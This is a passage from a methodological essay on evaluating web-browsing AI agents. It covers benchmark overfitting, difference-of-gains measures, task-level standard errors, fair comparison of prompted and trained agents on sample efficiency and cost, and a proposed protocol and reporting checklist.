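Changing the layout lowered the scores of all eight models, by between 4.5 and 13.4 points. Researchers could attribute a drop to the exemplars only if an agent with hand-written exemplars lost clearly more points than the same model with a general prompt. The double-click results mostly measure how well an agent adapts when a page breaks the usual conventions, which is a separate ability.

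Researchers should also read the altered prompts before trusting the results. Bhambri and colleagues replaced object names in ReAct's exemplars with synonyms, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. But their printed prompt shows that the replacement also changed parts of other words. Replacing "pen" turned "open" into "oballpointpen", so the exemplars showed the model a command that doesn't exist, and the drop is not good evidence that synonyms confuse the model.

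### Run the agent on tasks written by others

The most direct way to test a general claim about an agent is to run the finished agent on tasks that its designers never saw. Other people should write these tasks, because designers are likely to write tasks that suit their own agent. The 18 MiniWoB++ tasks intended as a hidden test set would be an easy place to start, but they are now public, so developers would have to confirm that they hadn't used them.

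A lower score on new tasks is ambiguous because the tasks may simply be harder. CompWoB had this problem, since its combined tasks were also longer. A fair test therefore needs a second agent that has the same model, actions and step limit but uses a generic prompt written without knowledge of the benchmark.

### Measure how much of the gain carries over

With scores for both prompts on both sets of tasks, researchers can calculate a difference of gains:

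difference of gains = (engineered − generic, on development tasks) − (engineered − generic, on held-out tasks)

In an invented example, the engineered prompt scores 95% on the development tasks and the generic prompt scores 75%. On held-out tasks, they score 62% and 58%. The engineered prompt's lead shrinks from 20 points to 4, a drop of 16 points.

The engineered prompt's score drops by 33 points, but the generic prompt's score also drops by 17, which suggests that about half of the engineered prompt's drop comes from harder tasks. The remaining 16 points are the part of its advantage over the generic prompt that didn't carry over to those tasks.

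*HarnessCompass* (2026) reports a case where much of the gain carried over to held-out tasks. An optimiser tuned a scaffold using GPT-5.4, and the researchers then ran the scaffold unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tasks used for tuning and from 70.2% to 73.6% on held-out tasks, a difference in gains of 4.6 points. The overall averages imply that only about a tenth of the tasks were used for tuning, so the gain on those tasks is less certain than the gain on held-out tasks.

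The gain on held-out tasks isn't enough by itself to detect overfitting. Wang and colleagues found an average held-out gain of zero. If the gain on the development tasks had also been zero, this would point to ineffective scaffolds, not overfitting.

The development scores should come from fresh seeds. Otherwise the first gain includes luck in choosing the prompt, which the measure can't distinguish from task-specific knowledge.

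### Why scores near 100% cause trouble

A score can't exceed 100%, which limits the gain on easy tasks. Suppose a generic prompt scores 92% on development tasks and an engineered one scores 99%, while on harder held-out tasks they score 50% and 60%. The gains are 7 and 10 points, so the difference is −3, which shows no sign of overfitting. But the engineered prompt eliminated seven-eighths of the failures on the development tasks and only a fifth of those on the held-out tasks.

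If the held-out tasks are too easy, a useful general improvement can look like overfitting. For example, if the generic prompt already scores 98% on them, the engineered prompt can add at most two percentage points. Tasks that are almost impossible for both prompts cause the same problem.

One solution is to compare odds, the number of successes per failure. In the example above, the engineered prompt multiplies the odds by 8.6 on the development tasks but only by 1.5 on the held-out ones. But odds are unstable near 100%, where one extra failure in 50 episodes can halve them. It is better to choose tasks on which the generic prompt has a middling success rate, and to report all four success rates.

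### Count tasks, not episodes

The result also needs a margin of error, which depends on the claim being made. Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of how the agent would score on new episodes of the same templates. For a claim about new tasks, the number of tasks tested matters most, because 50 login episodes provide little evidence of how well the agent books flights.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explains how to calculate standard errors when questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the one that treated every question as independent. Treating repeated answers to one question as independent also makes the standard error too small.

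An invented example shows the effect for web agents. Suppose the average success rate is 75% and the true rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error for a claim about new tasks would be:

| Test | Episodes in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 54 tasks, 5 episodes each | 270 | 4.0 points |
| 54 tasks, 50 episodes each | 2,700 | 3.5 points |
| 54 tasks, unlimited episodes | unlimited | 3.4 points |
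| 2,700 different tasks, 1 episode each | 2,700 | 0.8 points |

The second and fourth tests require about the same resources to run, but the one with 2,700 tasks is more than four times as precise. The difference comes from the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of episodes per task and ρ is the correlation between episodes of the same task. In this example, ρ is one-third and the design effect is 17.3, so the other test's 2,700 episodes give only as much precision as about 156 independent tasks.

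To find the margin of error for the difference of gains, researchers can resample the tasks:

1. For each task, calculate the engineered prompt's success rate minus the generic prompt's, using the same seeds for both.
2. Draw a random sample of development tasks, as many as in the original set, allowing repeats. Do the same for the held-out tasks.
3. Calculate the difference of gains for these samples.
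4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the tasks come in families, researchers should draw whole families, because related tasks, such as several email tasks, may succeed or fail together. The method becomes unreliable with few families, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as a usual minimum. Even with enough tasks, the calculation assumes that they are a random sample of the tasks the claim is about. Miller states this assumption explicitly, and it is doubtful for MiniWoB++, whose designers didn't draw its templates at random from the web.

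Suppose the hypothetical 16-point difference came from 54 development tasks and 18 held-out tasks, and that gains on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error would be 6.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 29 points. Adding 36 held-out tasks would reduce the standard error to 4.8 points. Running more episodes of the original 18 would help much less.

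## What does a fair comparison between prompted and trained agents require?

Kim and colleagues write that RCI needed 120 times fewer samples than WebN-T5 and 11,000 times fewer than CC-Net. Both ratios treat an example in a prompt as equal to a demonstration in a training set, although the two can take very different amounts of work to produce. The ratios also leave out most of the other work that went into preparing the prompted and trained agents.

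### What each side used

| Agent | Examples | Who produced them | Other preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Net | 2.4 million | 77 people, in about 6,300 hours | Reinforcement learning over billions of frames |
| Pix2Act | 1.3 million | Reused from CC-Net's collection | Pretraining on screenshots, 826,000 further episodes from a search program |
| WebGUM | 347,000, later 401,000 | Other agents | Pretrained language and vision models |
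| WebN-T5 | 12,000 | People, in a public collection | Pretrained language model |
| RCI, AdaPlanner, Synapse | One to four per task | Mostly the designers | Pretrained language model, unrecorded hours of prompt writing, unrecorded test runs |

Even the larger numbers don't all measure the same thing. Shaw and colleagues started with 1.3 million demonstrations for Pix2Act. According to *From Pixels to UI Actions*, they dropped the low-scoring ones, failed to convert about a fifth of the rest, and set aside a tenth for development, which left roughly 900,000 for training.

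WebGUM's demonstrations took very little human time. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models*, ran an existing trained agent 100 times on each task and kept the 2,800 successful runs. They trained a new model on those runs, then ran it 10,000 times per task to collect the 347,000 demonstrations. Later they added 54,000 demonstrations from Synapse for tasks that their model often failed, so WebGUM, like HTML-T5++, learned partly from Synapse's hand-written exemplars.

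### What the ratios measure

The figure of 120 is a ratio of totals and implies about 100 exemplars for RCI. The figure of 11,000 seems to be a per-task ratio, because CC-Net had about 23,000 demonstrations per task and RCI had about two exemplars. Dividing the totals would have given 24,000, but RCI attempted only slightly more than half of CC-Net's tasks.

A comparison between two trained agents had produced a similar ratio a year earlier. Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2022) reported in *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models* that their model, WebN-T5, completed 50% more tasks than the previous best supervised model with 192 times less data. The earlier model was apparently the version of CC-Net that learned only by imitation. CC-Net was trained from scratch, while WebN-T5 started from a language model pretrained on a great deal of text.

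Pretraining can greatly affect scores even when the demonstrations stay the same. *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (2023) describes HTML-T5, a model pretrained on web pages. After training on the same 12,000 demonstrations as WebN-T5, it scored 18.7 points higher on the same 56 tasks. Pretraining on screenshots raised Pix2Act's score from 17.1 to 66.5 when it was trained only by imitation. RCI used a much more capable language model than any of these, so its ratios partly reflect what that model learned in pretraining.

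The comparison changes further if we count hours instead of examples. CC-Net's demonstrations took about 9.5 seconds each on average (6,300 hours divided by 2.4 million). At that pace, WebN-T5's 12,000 demonstrations would take about 32 hours. RCI's designers would have spent the same amount of time if each of about 100 exemplars took them 19 minutes, including the time to run the agent and read its failures. Nobody recorded the real figure, but 19 minutes is not a lot of time to find out why an agent fails and write a hint that fixes it.

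The comparison with CC-Net is more secure. RCI's designers would have had to spend 63 hours on each exemplar to match CC-Net's 6,300 hours, which is very unlikely. But if they spent one hour on each, the saving in human time would be 63-fold, far below 11,000-fold.

The ratios still show how few examples a designer needs to add a task once a capable model and a working scaffold exist. The designer writes one or two, with no reward function and no training run. A small company that could not collect 23,000 demonstrations per task could do that.

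### Both sides prepared for the test

The charge of overfitting, which critics usually aim at prompted agents, also applies to trained agents whose developers trained them on the templates later used for testing. CC-Net trained on all 104 of its templates, and WebN-T5's demonstrations covered the 56 tasks in its results. WebGUM's training data came from thousands of attempts at its own test tasks. The tests used new episodes for all these agents, as they did for RCI, a prompted agent.

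The fair complaint about the sample-efficiency claim is therefore that it counts nearly all the examples given to the trained agents but only the finished exemplars given to the prompted one. The records for the trained agents are also incomplete. Humphreys and colleagues tuned CC-Net by hand over "a limited number of experiments" and didn't say how many.

### Conditions to match or report

Researchers can't always test two agents under identical conditions, but they can report the differences that affect the score, most obviously the set of tasks. *CAAP* compares several agents over a common set of 100 tasks and in effect counts any task an agent didn't attempt as a failure, which lowers WebGUM's score from 94.2% to 52.7%. A comparison should also state which templates each team saw while building its agent, because a shared list of tasks doesn't show this.

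Agents also receive different page content. CC-Net read both the screen and the page's code, and its performance fell by 75% when Humphreys and colleagues removed the code. Pix2Act had only the screen. WebGUM scored 88.7% with HTML and 94.2% with screenshots added, but it still scored 92.2% when random images replaced the screenshots. Most of the apparent benefit of seeing the page must have come from something else, such as the larger network.

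Actions are harder to equate, because each agent had an easier job in some respects. Kim and colleagues compared RCI with a version of CC-Net that was not given a list of text to type and had instead learned to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the text box.

That comparison removes CC-Net's advantage in typing but leaves RCI's advantage in clicking. RCI could name an element and click it directly, whereas CC-Net had to move a mouse pointer to the right spot on a 51-by-51 grid. Direct clicking didn't help CC-Net when Humphreys and colleagues tried it, but they had recorded their demonstrations with a mouse and hadn't tuned the agent for the change. WebN-T5 could only click and type, while RCI could also hover the mouse. The click-menu task requires hovering, and WebN-T5 scored 37% on it against RCI's 100%. Some of RCI's lead over WebN-T5 may come from its extra actions.

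Feedback during a test can raise scores more than the method being tested. Li and colleagues' retries, described earlier, depended on the benchmark reporting each failure. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied RCI's self-criticism to school arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 85.4% when the program stopped revising as soon as the answer was correct. Without that signal, accuracy fell to 72.8%, because the model changed correct answers to wrong ones. RCI had no such signal on the web tasks, so its scores there were not inflated in this way.

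The cleanest way to control for the base model is to use the same one for both agents, prompting it for one and training it further for the other. Researchers rarely hold even the scaffold constant. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier results for nine models on nine agent benchmarks, and found only two benchmarks where four or more of the models had been run with the same scaffold. They also found that some providers change a model's weights without changing its name, so a report should give the date of the run as well as the model's version. Practice has improved in places. Bai and colleagues (2026), for example, ran all eight of their models with the same controller.

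### Cost per task

A prompted agent can take little work to prepare but cost a lot to run. For a task with five actions, RCI makes about 13 calls to its language model: three to write, criticise and improve the plan, and at least two for each action. Pix2Act calls a model with 282 million parameters once per step. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that RCI costs more to run than an agent that queries the model once. Exemplars add to the cost because the agent resends them with every call that uses them.

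In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues divide the total into fixed costs, which developers pay once, and variable costs, which they pay for every task:

total cost = F + N × v

where F is the cost of preparation, N is the number of tasks the agent will carry out, and v is the cost of running it on one task. If training costs more at first but makes each run cheaper, the trained agent becomes the better buy after

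N = (F_trained − F_prompted) / (v_prompted − v_trained)

tasks. Suppose training costs $5,000 and then one cent per task, while writing a prompt costs $500 and then ten cents per task. The trained agent is cheaper overall after 50,000 tasks. This assumes that both agents succeed equally often and that the website never changes.

Prompts can also involve a trade-off between upfront cost and cost per task. On HotPotQA, a test that requires finding several Wikipedia articles to answer a question, Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that kept accuracy high with fewer and shorter examples. The prompt they found for GPT-3.5 cut the cost per task by 53% at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

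They also compared complex agents with very simple ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple agent asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests. Another also made the model's output gradually more random as it retried, and it matched the accuracy of the best complex agent. One of the complex agents cost over 50 times as much. The complex agents' developers had credited planning and reflection for the agents' scores, but hadn't tested whether repeated attempts would do as well.

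Web agents often can't check their own work in this way, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. But it shows why a comparison should include a simple agent with the same running budget. Otherwise, a scaffold may score higher only because it makes more calls.

The 2025 leaderboard made cost a standard part of the results, plotting accuracy against both dollars and tokens. It covers 21,730 runs, including web tasks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Readers can use the token counts to recalculate costs when prices change. Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy, and in most of the comparisons, setting a model to reason for longer lowered it. The researchers also ran an automated search of the logs and found that a scaffold with worked examples had leaked test data on a customer-service benchmark, so they excluded the scaffold.

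### Two questions that need different tests

A comparison can test which agent does best on a known task after any amount of preparation, or which adapts best to a new task on a fixed budget. The 2023 results bear mainly on the first question, but people often read them as answers to the second. Kim and colleagues, for instance, write that their approach lets the agent "generalize to unseen tasks with only a handful of demonstrations". Testing that claim would require giving the agent a new task and recording everything needed to make it work.

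For the first question, task-specific prompts are legitimate, as in the earlier example of a company that automates a single form. Even Synapse's filter for finding the cheapest flight is acceptable, because the company only cares whether the agent books the right flight. Humphreys and colleagues make a similar argument for training when they call their 2.4 million demonstrations a one-time cost.

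A test for this purpose should let each team prepare however it likes, then run the finished agents on fresh episodes and report the total cost for a realistic number of tasks, including repairs when the page changes. The test should also compare the agents with an ordinary hand-written program. On a form that never changes, such a program might be more reliable and far cheaper than either kind of agent, and a team that has already written half the solution in code should know how much the language model adds.

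For the second question, the same prompts are a problem unless the team writes them within the budget. The main CompWoB test came closer to this design, but it measured performance without further preparation rather than how quickly each kind of agent improves when someone works on a new task.

### A protocol for new tasks

The following design would measure that directly:

1. An independent group writes about 100 new tasks on websites that neither team has seen, and keeps them secret.
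2. Each team submits its general agent, including prompts, code and weights. The teams can spend as long as they like on this stage, but can't change anything afterwards. Both agents use the same base model, page content, actions and step limit.
3. The organisers recruit people who know how to write prompts and how to train models. For each task, they randomly assign one person to the prompted agent and another to the trained agent.
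4. Each person has one hour and a fixed amount of computing to prepare the agent for the task. The budget covers demonstrations, exemplars, filters, training and every practice run.
5. The organisers save a copy of the agent at the start, after 15 minutes and after the full hour.
6. They run each copy on fresh episodes, with one attempt per episode and no report of whether it succeeded.

Each task needs two people because someone who had already prepared one agent would know the task's difficulties when preparing the other. Random assignment keeps the more skilled people from all ending up on one side. Comparing the later copies with the one saved at the start shows how much the preparation added to what the general agent could already do.

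If the difference between the two agents varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 unrelated tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 points. This would be enough to detect a true difference of 7 points about 80% of the time. The preparation would take 200 hours of human work, around 3% of the time people spent on CC-Net's demonstrations.

Which method does better could depend on the size of the budget. Humphreys and colleagues found that training on a thousandth of their data, about six hours' worth, led to rapid overfitting and no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone. Pretrained models need less data. A small version of WebGUM scored 61.1% after training on 2,800 demonstrations, or about 50 per task, and a person working at the pace of CC-Net's demonstrators could record 50 in eight minutes. But that model learned from 56 tasks together, so 50 demonstrations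 of a single new task might teach it less. Results at several budgets would show whether one method overtakes the other, and where.

Hours of work and dollars of computing aren't interchangeable, so the organisers should report them separately and let readers apply their own wages and prices. The budget leaves out pretraining, which is reasonable when both agents share a base model and the cost is spread over many other uses. Leaving it out would be less reasonable if the base model had already seen the test websites, which is one reason to build new websites for the test.

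### What to report

Zhu and colleagues drew up 13 reporting requirements for agent benchmarks, including open code, protection against contamination, statistical significance and suitable baselines. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met all 13. The table below is a similar list for comparisons between agents, filled in for the two agents behind the 11,000-fold claim.

| Item | What to report | RCI | CC-Net |
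|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Known task or new task | Tested on known tasks, with a claim about new ones | Known tasks |
| Tasks | Full list, with exclusions and edits | 54 tasks; five removed, three added, six shortened | 104 tasks |
| Split | What developers saw before the test | The same templates | The same templates |
| Page content | Text, images, hidden content, filters | HTML, including hidden content | Page code and screen |
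| Actions | Every action, and any supplied answers | Direct clicks, free typing | Mouse and keyboard, text from a list |
| Feedback | Retries and success signals | Self-criticism, no success signal | Rewards during training |
| Base model | Version, date and pretraining | GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 on some tasks | None, trained from scratch |
| Examples | Number, source and how counted | About 100, though counts differ | 2.4 million from people |
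| Human effort | Hours for examples, code and failure analysis | Not reported | 6,300 hours of demonstrations; other work not reported |
| Development runs | Number of episodes and versions tried | Not reported | "Limited", number not reported |
| Running cost | Tokens, dollars and time per task | Not reported | Not reported |
| Precision | Episodes, training runs and margin of error | Apparently 50 episodes per task | One training run per version |
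| Simple baseline | A generic agent with the same model and budget | Not reported | Not reported |
| New tasks | Results on tasks outside development | None | None |
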